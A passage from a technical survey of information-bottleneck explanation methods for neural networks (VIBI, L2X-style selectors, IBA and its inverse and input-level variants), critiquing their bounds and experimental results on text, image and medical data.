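Meeting the condition would still not make the explanation faithful. Covert and colleagues warn that removing features in this way can make a feature look important even if the model does not use it, as happened to the duplicated feature with a trained reader.

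### VIBI's compression term

Bang, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining A Black-box By Using A Deep Variational Information Bottleneck Approach*, added the second half of the bottleneck objective. Their method, VIBI, maximises

I(T;Y) − β I(X;T), with T = *m* ⊙ x.

VIBI's features are called cognitive chunks, meaning units a person can recognise, such as a word, a sentence or a 4×4-pixel patch. The selector and the trained reader work as in L2X, and the user still sets *k*. With β = 0, VIBI is L2X, so any real difference between the two must come from the compression term.

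Bang and colleagues illustrate the purpose of the I(X;T) term with a review that often repeats "great". They argue that the explanation "great, great" is less brief than "great, thought-provoking", although both contain two words, because the first has more mutual information with the review. This is hard to reconcile with the definition. Someone who has seen one "great" learns little from the second, so the repeated word should add less to I(X;T) than a new one would. The repetition does count against "great, great", but through I(T;Y), because it wastes one of only two available words.

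The term also changes on the way to something computable. The appendix to the paper starts from the fact that T contains nothing that is not already in X and *m* together:

I(X;T) ≤ I(X;(X,*m*)) = I(X;*m*) + H(X|*m*) ≤ I(X;*m*) + H(X).

H(X) does not depend on the selector, so they drop it. They then bound I(X;*m*) with a reference distribution for masks, s(*m*), in the same way that VIB bounds I(X;T). The loss for one input is

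E[−log q(y|*m* ⊙ x)] + β KL(p(*m*|x), s(*m*)).

The inequality is correct, but it does not limit how much of the input the mask reveals. For a discrete input, such as a word sequence or digital image, I(X;T) can never exceed H(X), because T cannot hold more information about the input than the input contains. The right-hand side is at least H(X) for every mask, so reducing I(X;*m*) does not force I(X;T) to fall.

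An input of two independent fair bits shows what can happen. A hidden bit appears as a blank.

| What the mask shows | I(X;*m*) | Bound | I(X;T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| First bit | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Both bits | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| First bit if it is 1, otherwise second bit | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |

A mask that is the same for every input has I(X;*m*) = 0 however much it shows, so the bound is the same whether it shows everything or nothing. The bound is higher for a mask that shows only part of the input but varies with it. This follows from the inequality in the paper. The term penalises masks that vary with the input, and *k* determines how much they show. This penalty is odd because the method is meant to choose different features for different inputs.

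The computed term, the average KL divergence, equals I(X;*m*) plus the KL divergence of the overall distribution of masks from the reference. Bang and colleagues require only that the reference give the KL a simple formula. If the reference is uniform over the words of a 50-word review, a selector that always picks one particular word has a KL of log₂ 50 ≈ 5.6 bits per draw, while one that picks uniformly at random has a KL of zero. The term may therefore also discourage definite choices. Neither I(X;*m*) nor the average KL measures how many features are shown.

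In the conference version of the paper, Bang, Xie and colleagues (2021) acknowledge that selecting whole chunks departs from the strict idea that a good explanation is the most compressed one, but say it makes explanations easier to understand. The bound is a second departure from the theory, and it affects the meaning of β more.

Their own results for different values of β fit this reading. In the exact objective, no selection scores better than showing nothing once β reaches 1. VIBI has to show something because *k* is fixed, but a strong penalty on information should still push it towards uninformative selections. For reviews explained by one sentence, the reader's accuracy was 73.1% at β = 0.1 and 73.4% at β = 100. For digits explained by four patches, it fell from 77.5% to 68.1% over the same range, but at β = 0.01 it was only 65.0%. A selector can keep a heavy penalty on variation low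 by choosing nearly the same patches for every image. Four patches near the centre would still reveal quite a lot about most digits, though they would describe digits in general more than the particular image.

### What VIBI's experiments measured

Bang and colleagues explained a recurrent network (an LSTM) that classifies IMDB reviews with 87% accuracy and a small convolutional network that recognises MNIST digits with 97% accuracy. They report two kinds of fidelity, both of which measure how often the trained reader's prediction matches the explained model's output. For approximator fidelity, the reader receives the soft mask from training, in which unselected chunks are scaled down but not removed, and the prediction is an average over 12 random masks. For rationale fidelity, it receives only the top *k* chunks, with zeros everywhere else. All figures below are percentages, with β = 0.1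 for VIBI.

| Selection | Approximator: L2X | Approximator: VIBI | Rationale: L2X | Rationale: VIBI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review, one sentence | 87.6 | 87.7 | 72.7 | 73.1 |
| Review, five words | 73.8 | 74.4 | 63.8 | 65.7 |
| Review, three five-word phrases | 83.3 | 83.5 | 69.4 | 66.0 |
| Digit, four 4×4 patches | 95.3 | 94.8 | 65.0 | 77.5 |
| Digit, six 4×4 patches | 95.7 | 95.6 | 51.1 | 70.1 |
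| Digit, ten 4×4 patches | 96.5 | 96.7 | 83.5 | 93.3 |

VIBI and L2X score almost the same on approximator fidelity. VIBI scores higher on rationale fidelity in nine of the paper's ten comparisons, sometimes by a wide margin. L2X scores higher in the remaining one, which uses three five-word phrases.

The drop between the two measures is more informative than the comparison between the methods. With four patches, VIBI's reader scores 94.8% when the faint patches are included and 77.5% when they are removed, while L2X's scores fall from 95.3% to 65.0%. Bang and colleagues describe the difference as information that gets through "a narrow crack" in the relaxation. A dimmed patch keeps its information because all 16 pixels are scaled by the same factor, leaving the shape intact for a network to learn to use. The Gumbel noise changes how dim each patch is but adds no noise to individual pixels.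 Some of the drop may also occur because the reader was trained on soft masks and then given hard ones.

Bang and colleagues take the higher rationale fidelity as evidence that the compression term helps. The improvement is fairly consistent in direction, but the numbers are noisy. They ran each method three times and reported the best result. The 95% intervals, at most one percentage point either way, are about as wide as the number of test inputs alone would produce, so they don't capture variation between training runs. That variation looks large. L2X scores 65.0% with four patches and 51.1% with six, although six patches can contain everything that four do. With six patches, VIBI scores 85.8% at β = 0.001 and about 70% at the next three settings. If the compression term does help, it may do so by making training more stable rather than by making explanations briefer.

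Neither fidelity measure involves running the explained model on the selected features, so a high score could come from features that the model ignores. Post-hoc accuracy, which Chen and colleagues had used a year earlier, does involve this step and would have made the comparison more informative.

Bang and colleagues also asked people to guess the classifier's output from five words, using only reviews that it had classified correctly. Five workers judged each selection and could answer positive, negative or neutral. They matched the classifier 44.7% of the time with VIBI's words and 35.6% with L2X's. The paper presents this as VIBI giving better explanations. A table in its appendix also gives the wrong and neutral answers, which complicate matters:

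| Method | Right | Wrong | Neutral | Right, excluding neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIBI | 44.7% | 33.1% | 22.3% | 57% |
| L2X | 35.6% | 18.8% | 45.6% | 65% |
| Gradient saliency | 34.2% | 23.6% | 42.2% | 59% |
| LIME | 33.8% | 17.4% | 48.8% | 66% |

People were more likely to give an opinion when shown VIBI's words, so VIBI produced both the most right answers and the most wrong ones. Among people who gave an opinion, VIBI had the lowest share of right answers. Whether that makes it better or worse depends on how harmful it is to be misled. Bang and colleagues explain LIME's low score by noting that it often selected words such as "that" and "the", which have no sentiment. The samples were also small, at 200 reviews for VIBI and 100 for each other method.

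For digits, graduate students rated the highlighted patches from 0 to 5. VIBI averaged 3.5, gradient saliency 3.4 and L2X 1.9. The students were asked whether the patches captured the key characteristics of the digit, so the ratings measure plausibility.

The most practical experiment used a model that predicts whether a T-cell receptor, a protein on an immune cell, will bind to a particular fragment of a tumour protein. The model found 79% of the binding pairs in the database it came from, but only 40% in a second database. Bang and colleagues used VIBI to decide which predictions to trust. They counted explanations as matched if VIBI selected the same amino acids in the same positions for a new receptor as for a known receptor that binds the same fragment. For five of the six fragments they tested, the model gave significantly higher scores to pairs with matched explanations. All pairs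 in the second database bind, so higher scores were more accurate. They conclude that a positive prediction with a matched explanation is safe to accept, but they could not have found false positives in a database with no non-binding pairs. Receptors with matching amino acids are also probably more similar to the training data, so measuring sequence similarity might have worked as well.

### Selectors with a prior on each feature

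VIBI's compression term cannot control the length of an explanation because every mask comes from the same number of draws. A selector can instead decide on each feature separately. It gives feature *j* its own probability θ of being kept, and these probabilities do not have to add up to 1. The reference distribution keeps every feature with the same probability π, which the user chooses, regardless of the input. This is a Bernoulli prior, named after the distribution of a single yes-or-no event. The KL divergence is then a sum over features, and each one contributes

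θ log₂(θ/π) + (1 − θ) log₂[(1 − θ)/(1 − π)] bits.

With π = 0.2, the cost of one feature is as follows.

| Probability of keeping the feature | Cost in bits |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 |
| 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 1.65 |
| 1 | 2.32 |

Keeping a feature for certain adds exactly 2 bits more to this term than dropping it for certain. In a 100-word review, the term is therefore 32 + 2*n* bits for a definite selection of *n* words, and 232 bits for the whole review. The term controls how much the selector keeps. For definite selections, it amounts to a fixed penalty per feature, which is how INVASE, another selector method from 2018, limits its selections, according to Covert and colleagues. The penalty is log₂[(1 − π)/π] bits, so it rises as π gets smaller. It is zero at π = 0.5, and above 0.5 the term penalizes dropping a feature more than keeping it.

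The distance between the masks that the selector produces and the masks that the prior expects keeps explanations short, although it is only slack in the derivation of the bound. The mutual information between input and mask can't do this, because a mask that always shows the whole review still has I(X;*m*) = 0. That mask's 232 bits come entirely from the distance to the prior. Setting π is much like setting *k*, except that the number of selected features can vary, so a review with one decisive phrase can get a shorter explanation than one with scattered hints.

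The penalty is zero if the selector keeps each word at random with probability 0.2, and 72 bits if it always keeps 20 particular words and drops the other 80. Training therefore moves a word's probability away from 0.2 only when this reduces the prediction error enough to offset the added penalty, so words that do not help the prediction stay near 0.2.

*An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction* (2020) uses such a prior for text. The selector picks a rationale, the part of a document that supports an answer, and a predictor answers from the rationale alone. On ERASER, a collection of language tasks for which people have marked the relevant passages, this approach outperformed earlier ones that penalise the size of the mask directly, both in task performance and in agreement with the human-marked passages. For most of the tasks, adding human rationales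 for fewer than 25% of the training examples closed the gap with models that use the full text. The agreement with people is evidence of plausibility, but the task accuracy is better evidence of sufficiency because the predictor uses only the rationale.

*Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism* (2022) applies the idea to graphs, such as molecules, where atoms are nodes and bonds are edges. Its method, GSAT, randomly drops edges during training to block information that is irrelevant to the label. The explanation is the part of the graph where training has reduced this randomness. The paper reports that GSAT doesn't need to assume the relevant part is small or connected. It also reports that GSAT can remove spurious correlations, which helps the model generalise. The paper claims to reveal a potentially severe problem with post-hoc methods that optimise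 a bottleneck objective.

L2X and VIBI explain a frozen model and use its output as Y, while the rationale method and GSAT train a new model and use the true label as Y. INVASE also trains on true labels, and Covert and colleagues treat its predictor as the model being explained. When the reader is itself the explained model, it cannot rely on features that the explained model ignores, although label leakage remains possible. But the explanation applies only to the new model, so it would not tell a bank why its existing system rejected an applicant.

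## Adding noise inside the explained network, 2020

IBA needs no new predictor, so a researcher can apply it to a system that is already in use. Schulz and colleagues place the bottleneck between two layers of a frozen image classifier. The bottleneck replaces part of the earlier layers' output with noise, and the later layers predict a class from what is left. The later layers therefore serve as the predictor, and they never train on noisy activations. Unlike L2X, the method requires access to the network's activations and gradients.

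### How noise replaces the signal

Let R be the activations at the chosen layer. In ResNet-50, Schulz and colleagues use the end of the conv3 block, where R is a 28×28 grid of locations with 512 channels at each, or 401,408 numbers. In VGG-16, an older and simpler classifier, they use layer conv4_1, where R has the same dimensions.

Before explaining anything, the researcher runs the network on ordinary images and records the mean μ and standard deviation σ of every activation. The documentation for IBA suggests about 10,000 images. For the image to explain, the bottleneck then calculates

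T = *m*R + (1 − *m*)ε

separately for each activation, where ε is Gaussian noise with that activation's own μ and σ. At *m* = 1 the activation passes unchanged. At *m* = 0 the next layer receives a typical value that has nothing to do with the image.

The formula shrinks the signal as it adds noise because the later layers were trained on activations of a certain size, and adding noise to the full signal would make them larger. The correction is imperfect, so a half-masked activation is still slightly unusual for those layers. With a fixed mask of 0.5, signal and noise each contribute a quarter of the original variance, so T has only half the variance of R. Schulz and colleagues also point out that the mean can shift, since the mask and the activations both depend on the image.

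The loss has the form derived for VIB:

−log q(y|T) + β × [sum over activations of KL(p(t|x), s(t))].

Here q is the frozen network's probability for the class the user wants explained, and the reference distribution s(t) is the same Gaussian that supplies the noise. This Gaussian treats all activations as independent even though they aren't, an error that can only make the computed information too high.

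### The cost of one activation

For a single image R is fixed, so the only randomness in T comes from ε. T is then Gaussian with mean *m*R + (1 − *m*)μ and standard deviation (1 − *m*)σ. It helps to measure the activation in standard deviations from its usual value:

u = (R − μ)/σ.

On this scale the reference distribution has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while T has mean *m*u and standard deviation 1 − *m*. Putting these into the formula for the cost of one VIB component gives

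½[(1 − *m*)² + *m*²u² − 1 − 2 ln(1 − *m*)] nats.

*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* derives a more general version, which reduces to this one when its extra prior mask is zero.

The table gives the information penalty in bits. The last two columns are for the case where the activation really is Gaussian and the mask is the same for every image, so that the average penalty can be compared with the true mutual information.

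| Mask *m* | Cost at u = 0 | Cost at u = 2 | Average cost | True I(R;T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 1.18 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 2.61 | 4.94 | 3.19 | 3.18 |
| 0.993 | 6.50 | 9.35 | 7.21 | 7.21 |

The penalty is zero only at *m* = 0 and grows without limit as *m* approaches 1, so the optimiser never sets *m* to 1. The penalty applies even to an activation at its usual value, because learning that the activation is ordinary is also information. At *m* = 0.5 the bound exceeds the true value by 0.14 bits even under these ideal conditions, because T has half the variance of the reference.

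IBA's heatmap shows these penalties rather than the mask. With the same mask of 0.5, an activation two standard deviations from its mean looks more than twice as important as one at its mean. The term u² depends only on the image and the earlier layers, so a region with unusual activations can look brighter than an ordinary one even if the later layers depend on both equally.

### Fitting a mask to one image

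Schulz and colleagues recommend the Per-Sample Bottleneck, which fits a new mask to every image:

1. Give each activation a parameter α and set *m* = sigmoid(α), which keeps *m* between 0 and 1. Start every α at 5, so that *m* is 0.993 and the network behaves almost normally.
2. Blur the mask within each channel, using a Gaussian kernel with a standard deviation of one grid cell.
3. Make ten copies of the image's activations, add different noise to each, and run the later layers.
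4. Calculate the loss and adjust α with the Adam optimiser at a learning rate of 1. Repeat for ten steps, which makes 100 runs of the model in total.
5. Calculate the cost of each activation under the final mask and add up the costs over the channels at each location.
6. Enlarge the resulting 28×28 map to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation, and convert nats to bits.

The mask is blurred during optimisation because convolutional networks skip some positions when they reduce the resolution of a feature map. Without the blur, the optimiser can close the mask at the skipped positions without affecting the prediction, and the heatmap turns into a grid. Blurring the finished heatmap instead would hide the grid, but it would not average the gradients of neighbouring positions, as blurring during optimisation does.

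The software also has to handle activations that are almost always zero. Their σ is tiny, so a small deviation gives an enormous u. The documentation lists a minimum σ of 0.01, and a neuron counts as active only if it is nonzero in more than 1% of the sampled images.

The second version, the Readout Bottleneck, trains a selector on the whole training set. The frozen network first processes the image without noise. The selector collects feature maps from several depths, including the final layer, resizes them to a common grid, and predicts the mask with three small convolutional layers. During training, the network then runs again with noise added, and the loss is computed from this second run. After training, producing a heatmap takes a single run of the network. This design is close to L2X's, except that the explained model itself makes predictions from the masked features, and the loss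 penalizes the information each mask lets through, measured in bits. Like L2X, the selector is weak on unusual inputs.

### What β does

The sum over 401,408 activations is far larger than the classification loss, so Schulz and colleagues divide β by the number of activations, *k*. Their preferred setting of 10/*k* therefore means ten times the average cost per activation. They tried β across four orders of magnitude on ResNet-50. The accuracy columns give how often the true class came out on top with the mask in place:

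| β | Per-Sample: cost per activation | Per-Sample: accuracy | Readout: cost per activation | Readout: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting mask | 2.500 | 76.0% | 2.500 | 76.0% |
| 0.01/*k* | 3.174 | 100.0% | 1.822 | 76.1% |
| 0.1/*k* | 0.525 | 96.3% | 0.628 | 75.6% |
| 1/*k* | 0.248 | 100.0% | 0.222 | 73.5% |
| 10/*k* | 0.098 | 98.4% | 0.079 | 66.0% |
| 100/*k* | 0.019 | 42.7% | 0.023 | 30.2% |

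The network is right 76.0% of the time without a mask and 98.4% of the time with a Per-Sample mask at the preferred setting, even though the mask removes most of the information. Accuracy rises because the loss rewards a high probability for the chosen class, whatever the network originally predicted. Schulz and colleagues attribute the increase to the mask learning to suppress negative evidence, meaning evidence for other classes. The Readout selector does not receive the true label, and its accuracy barely rises above the original.

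This differs from L2X and VIBI, which try to preserve the explained model's output, including its mistakes. For about 22% of the images in this test, the IBA mask changed a wrong answer to the right one. A map for such an image shows what could make the network output "goldfish" rather than why it output "orange". The user can reduce this problem by choosing the network's own top class as the target. Even then, if the network gave that class a probability of only 60%, the mask will probably show evidence that raises it to nearly 100%.

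The mask also has 401,408 adjustable values, all fitted to one image. So some of the improvement could come from combinations of channels that happen to push the network towards the target, just as tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an image can change a classifier's output. The blur limits such combinations between neighbouring locations but not between channels.

The bound measures information loosely. At β = 10/*k*, the tabulated average of 0.098 nats per activation adds up to roughly 39,000 nats per image over 401,408 activations, compared with about 31 nats (45 bits) for VIB. Some of the difference probably arises because VIB's new layers had adapted to the bottleneck. Most of the rest is probably double counting, since neighbouring activations and related channels carry much of the same information and the bound counts it separately for each.

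The same looseness explains the tiny values of β. With the exact objective, showing the output is worthwhile until β reaches 1. But IBA already discards everything at β = 1000/*k*, which is about 0.0025, and gives the correct class a probability of 0.

The table's starting value of 2.500 at *m* = 0.993 is hard to reconcile with the formula, which gives an average of 5.0 nats for activations with the recorded mean and variance. A missing factor of two would not change the order of the features in any map, but it would matter to anyone who takes the units literally.

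The choice of layer is a compromise, because a later layer's coarser grid makes the map blurrier when enlarged, while the Gaussian reference fits an earlier layer's activations badly. *Comprehensive Information Bottleneck for Unveiling Universal Attribution to Interpret Vision Transformers* (2025) objects to relying on any single layer because that neglects evidence distributed across the others.

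### What a score of zero guarantees

Schulz and colleagues introduce their guarantee with a photograph of a locomotive. If an earlier method's attribution map highlighted the tracks and gave the locomotive a low score, nobody could be certain that the network was ignoring the locomotive. IBA's estimate of the information used is never too low on average, so they argue that a region with zero bits is not necessary for the prediction.

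The central part of this is sound and doesn't require information theory. If *m* is 0 throughout a region of the feature map, the later layers receive only noise from that region, so they compute their output without its activations.

But this does not show that the network ignores the locomotive. The guarantee establishes only that the network can do without the region the mask drops. If the tracks and the locomotive are each enough for the output, as in the "either" model, the mask can drop the locomotive even if the network relies mainly on it when there is no noise.

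A region that scores zero can still strongly affect the output. In a photograph of a dog beside a cat, the cat lowers the probability of "dog". A mask fitted to "dog" blocks the cat, because this both lets less information through and removes evidence for a rival class. The cat therefore scores zero, which is correct in the sense that the network does not need it to predict "dog", but the cat is still relevant to why the network was only 55% sure.

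The guarantee also applies only to activations, whereas a user looks at pixels. At the end of conv3 in ResNet-50, each location can receive input from a square about 90 pixels wide in a 224-pixel-wide image. Closing the mask at one location therefore does not block the pixels underneath it, because surrounding locations receive input from them too. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation* makes a related criticism of the enlargement step. It argues that interpolating the map and combining its channels only approximates the information in the input, and makes sense only for convolutional networks, whose feature maps keep the layout of the image. In an LSTM that classifies film reviews, the paper found that hidden-layer scores did not translate into sensible scores for words.

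In practice the scores are close to but not exactly zero. Adam moves each α by roughly 1 per step at this learning rate, so ten steps take it from 5 to about −5 and leave *m* at about 0.007. With all 512 channels at that value, a location passes about 0.05 bits, which is small enough to ignore in most cases.

Working with a single image is more of a problem for the theory, because mutual information and its bound are both averages over inputs. The Per-Sample version calculates the bound's term for one image, using a mask made for that image. This value can be lower than the image's true share of the information.

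Suppose two images are equally likely, and a single activation lies one standard deviation below its mean in the first and one above in the second. The mask is 0 for the first image and 0.99 for the second. T is therefore broad noise for the first image and a narrow spike for the second, so anyone who sees T can nearly always tell which image it came from, and I(X;T) is close to 1 bit. The computed information is 0 bits for the first image and 6.6 bits for the second. The average is 3.3 bits, so the bound holds. But the first image's own share of the mutual information is also about 1 bit, and its map shows zero. The map misses this bit because it comes from the choice of mask, which T reveals when its value falls outside the narrow spike.

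The frozen layers were never trained on such masks, so they had no chance to learn this kind of code. The practical guarantee about closed activations still holds, because it depends only on what reaches the later layers in one run. The claim that the heatmap gives an upper bound on the information from each region of this particular image is weaker.

Schulz and colleagues present measuring in bits as another advantage, suggesting that it makes different models and inputs comparable. Their opening example assigns up to 3 bits per pixel to the faces of monkeys and almost none to a tree. Comparing regions of one map seems reasonable, but comparing networks is riskier because of the double counting. Duplicating every channel at the chosen layer and halving the weights that lead out of it would leave the network's output unchanged for every clean image, but applying the same mask to both copies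 would double the number of bits measured.

### The original experiments

Schulz and colleagues compared IBA with ten baselines on the ImageNet validation images. The table shows the main results, with β = 10/*k* for IBA. Grad-CAM weights the activation maps of the last convolutional layer by their gradients, and Guided Grad-CAM combines it with Guided Backpropagation. The last two columns give the overlap with bounding boxes. Higher is better in every column.

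| Method | Degradation, ResNet-50, 8×8 tiles | Degradation, ResNet-50, 14×14 | Degradation, VGG-16, 8×8 | Degradation, VGG-16, 14×14 | Boxes, ResNet-50 | Boxes, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBA, Per-Sample | 0.572 | 0.571 | 0.582 | 0.585 | 0.620 | 0.593 |
| IBA, Readout | 0.536 | 0.536 | 0.490 | 0.536 | 0.484 | 0.437 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.565 | 0.577 | 0.555 | 0.576 | 0.468 | 0.419 |
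| Grad-CAM | 0.536 | 0.541 | 0.510 | 0.517 | 0.465 | 0.399 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.491 | 0.515 | 0.460 | 0.493 | 0.388 | 0.373 |
| Random | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.167 | 0.167 |

The Per-Sample version comes first in five of the six columns and narrowly loses to Guided Grad-CAM in the other. Where IBA wins on degradation, its margins are small, between 0.007 and 0.027. Schulz and colleagues chose IBA's settings by a grid search optimizing the degradation score itself, while the baselines ran with their developers' suggested settings. The ranges they list for learning rate, β, number of steps, batch size and smoothing allow 3,024 combinations. A search of that size could easily produce a 0.007 advantage, so the degradation results show little more than that IBA is competitive with Guided Grad-CAM. The choice of β did not matter much, though, since 1/*k* and 10/*k* gave nearly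 equal scores.

Guided Grad-CAM's strong result is a reason for caution. Guided Backpropagation, one of its two components, fails the weight-randomisation test but still has a degradation score of 0.491 on ResNet-50. A map can evidently score well on degradation without depending much on what the network learned.

The bounding-box result is much clearer. Over 11,849 images, 62.0% of IBA's top pixels fall inside the box for ResNet-50, against 46.8% for the best baseline. IBA leads by the same 15.2 percentage points on VGG-16, where the best baseline scores 44.1%. That baseline is a version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces the output backwards through the network. The grid search did not target this measure directly. However, the measure tests plausibility, and IBA may have a built-in advantage. It penalises every bit of background and blurs its mask, so it tends to produce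 compact patches, which suit rectangular boxes around objects.

For sensitivity-n, scoring individual pixels hardly separated the methods because every correlation was in the lowest tenth of the scale, so Schulz and colleagues masked 8×8 tiles instead. IBA had the highest correlation when the test masked more than about 2,000 pixels. For smaller areas, Occlusion did best, as expected. It hides one patch at a time and records the drop in output, so its score for a tile is what the test measures when it removes only that tile.

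The weight-randomisation test used 200 images and a similarity index that equals 1 for identical maps. Randomising only the final layer lowered the similarity of IBA's maps by around 0.4. SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, which average gradients over several versions of the image, changed more. LRP and Guided Backpropagation kept producing similar maps even after much of the network had been randomised. IBA therefore passes the test, although a similarity of about 0.6 is still high for a network with a random final layer. One possible reason is that randomising the last layer leaves the activations at conv3 untouched, so every u in the cost formula stays the same and only the mask can change.

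### Recovering redundant evidence

When a photograph shows several monkeys, one face may be enough to identify the class, so a map that omits the others has only a small fault. Omitting a lesion from the map of a medical scan can be serious, because a doctor wants to see every lesion. For this reason, Khakzar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) changed the objective in *Explaining COVID-19 and Thoracic Pathology Model Predictions by Identifying Informative Input Features*. They describe IBA as a preservation game, in which the mask keeps the least information that preserves the output. Their Inverse IBA is a deletion game, in which the mask marks the least information whose removal destroys the output.

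The change takes two steps. The classification term now receives the complement of what the mask marks,

T_inv = (1 − *m*)R + *m*ε,

and its sign flips, so the optimiser minimises

β × [information cost of *m*] − [−log q(y|T_inv)].

The first term still pushes *m* towards 0, while the second pushes it towards 1 wherever replacing the activation with noise lowers the network's confidence in the class.

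On the "either" model, Inverse IBA works as Khakzar and colleagues intended. Deleting one feature doesn't change the output, so the mask must mark both. The "both" model is a counterexample to their conclusion that Inverse IBA identifies all regions with predictive information. Deleting either feature destroys that model's output, so Inverse IBA need not mark the other, whereas the original IBA would mark both. The original IBA finds a smallest sufficient set and Inverse IBA finds a smallest necessary set, and each can leave out features that the model uses.

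Cross-entropy grows without limit as the probability of the class approaches zero. The flipped term therefore rewards making the network confident that the disease is absent more than making it undecided, even though removing all evidence should leave it undecided.

Khakzar and colleagues tested both versions on a DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, with two collections of chest X-rays. In the NIH collection, experts drew boxes around signs of eight conditions. In BrixIA, doctors divided the lungs into six regions and graded the severity of Covid-19 in each from 0 to 3. The table gives the average overlap between the maps and the marked regions, where 1 is a perfect match.

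| Task | IBA | Inverse IBA |
|---|---|---|
| NIH, eight conditions | 0.114 | 0.088 |
| BrixIA, severity 0 or 1 | 0.145 | 0.194 |
| BrixIA, severity 2 | 0.130 | 0.245 |
| BrixIA, severity 3 | 0.222 | 0.243 |

Inverse IBA does better where a patient often has several affected regions, and worse on the NIH images. In one BrixIA example, for the output "severity 3", IBA highlighted only two of the regions with that grade, while Inverse IBA highlighted all of them but also a region with grade 1. The deletion test is better evidence about the network than overlap with doctors' marks. In that test, removing what Inverse IBA highlighted lowered the output more than removing what IBA highlighted. This is expected, because Inverse IBA's objective optimises for it.

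They also extended IBA to networks that output a number instead of a class. One of their losses is the squared difference between the output with noise and the original output. It penalizes predictions that are too high as much as those that are too low, which discourages the mask from pushing the output beyond its original value. They applied this approach to a network trained only on each patient's total severity, from 0 to 18. The maps still correlated with the doctors' grades for individual regions, at 0.44 and 0.48 for two versions of the loss, while random maps had a correlation of almost zero. The network had apparently learned roughly where the disease was.

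Another of their comparisons shows that such maps can reveal differences between classifiers that accuracy figures miss. They trained two NIH classifiers, one with extra weight on the rarer positive labels. Both performed almost equally, with areas under the ROC curve of 0.788 and 0.790, a standard measure of how well a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones. But Inverse IBA's maps for the weighted classifier had an average overlap of 0.065 with the experts' boxes, compared with 0.024 for the other. The weighted classifier probably relied more on the disease itself, though both overlaps are very low.

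Demir, Irmakci and colleagues (2021), in *Information Bottleneck Attribution for Visual Explanations of Diagnosis and Prognosis*, applied the original objective to CT scans of lungs with Covid-19. Four physicians compared IBA with Grad-CAM on 30 scans. They preferred IBA by a large margin and rated its localisation as satisfactory in most cases. Demir and colleagues acknowledge that IBA tends to underestimate the affected region, which they attribute to minimising information. Grad-CAM highlighted too much, including parts of a healthy scan.

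The physicians judged whether the maps matched the lesions, which may not reveal much about the classifier. The classifier was right for 73.87% of the test scans, while labelling every scan as Covid-19 would have been right for about 77%. Demir and colleagues also cut both methods' maps to the outline of the lungs, so the physicians could not have seen whether the classifier used a marking at the edge of the scan. They displayed the mask itself, whereas Schulz and colleagues display the amount of information in bits, so the two studies' heatmaps do not show quite the same quantity.

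Results are more mixed in tests that depend on the network's behaviour. *Pixel-Level Explanation of Multiple Instance Learning Models in Biomedical Single Cell Images* (Sadafi, Adonkina and colleagues, 2023) compares IBA, Grad-CAM, LRP and the input-level version of IBA on networks that diagnose types of leukaemia from all of a patient's blood-cell images together. The comparison used two tests, remove-and-retrain and insertion and deletion. On a dataset of 106 patients, Grad-CAM did best in both. On a second dataset, of 242 patients, LRP and IBA led in remove-and-retrain, while LRP and the input-level version led in insertion and deletion.

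IBA's maps for the smaller collection often covered the red blood cells around the white cell that a specialist would examine. The maps might be wrong, or the network might have picked up something in the surroundings. Grad-CAM's better test results on that collection favour the first explanation. But the test set had only about 21 patients, and the network's 65% accuracy varied by seven percentage points between training runs, so the two methods' ranking could well change with another sample.

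## Where the noise goes: the input, one layer or all layers, 2020 to 2025

InputIBA, the input-level method in the leukaemia comparison, adds noise to the pixels. Zhang, Khakzar and colleagues introduced it in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* to avoid a compromise in IBA, which produces blurry maps at a deep layer and has a poor Gaussian fit at an early one. A poor fit makes the bound overestimate the information. Using a photograph of a broom, they moved IBA's bottleneck step by step from layer conv4_1 of VGG-16 to conv1_1, the first layer. As the bottleneck approached the input, the scores spread evenly over the picture and the broom faded from the map.

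One reason is that neighbouring pixels are often nearly identical. Suppose a 4×4 patch of clear sky consists of 16 identical pixels, their shared value varies between images with a variance of 1, and the mask is 0.5 for all of them. The 16 noisy copies together carry 2.0 bits about the patch. IBA's bound sums a separate term for each pixel, as though the pixels were independent, and totals 10.2 bits. Because this penalty is about five times the actual information, the optimiser hides pixels that the network needs.

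### A mask on the pixels

InputIBA uses a deep layer, where the Gaussian reference works, to guide a mask at the input:

1. Fit an ordinary IBA mask at a deep layer, conv4_1 in VGG-16. The result is a set of noisy activations that still produce the output.
2. Find a mask *g* for the input, such that the noisy image produces the same distribution of activations at that layer.
3. Fit a second bottleneck on the input, with its own mask *m*, and use the noisy image from step 2 to build the reference distribution.

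Step 2 uses a generative adversarial model. The generator's adjustable parts are *g* and the mean and standard deviation of the noise. The discriminator, a small network, learns to tell the generator's activations from those of step 1, while the generator learns to make them harder to tell apart.

In step 3, T is *m*x + (1 − *m*)ε, as in IBA, except that x is now a pixel. With u again the pixel's distance from its mean in standard deviations, the cost of one pixel is

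ln[(1 − *gm*)/(1 − *m*)] + [(1 − *m*)² + u²*m*²(1 − *g*)²] / [2(1 − *gm*)²] − ½ nats.

For a pixel with u = 2, the cost in bits is as follows.

| Mask *g* from step 2 | Cost at *m* = 0.5 | Cost at *m* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.18 | 4.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 3.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.04 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

IBA's full penalty applies to a pixel that step 2 hid completely, and no penalty applies to one it kept completely. The optimiser can therefore leave useful pixels visible even though the Gaussian bound would have penalised them heavily.

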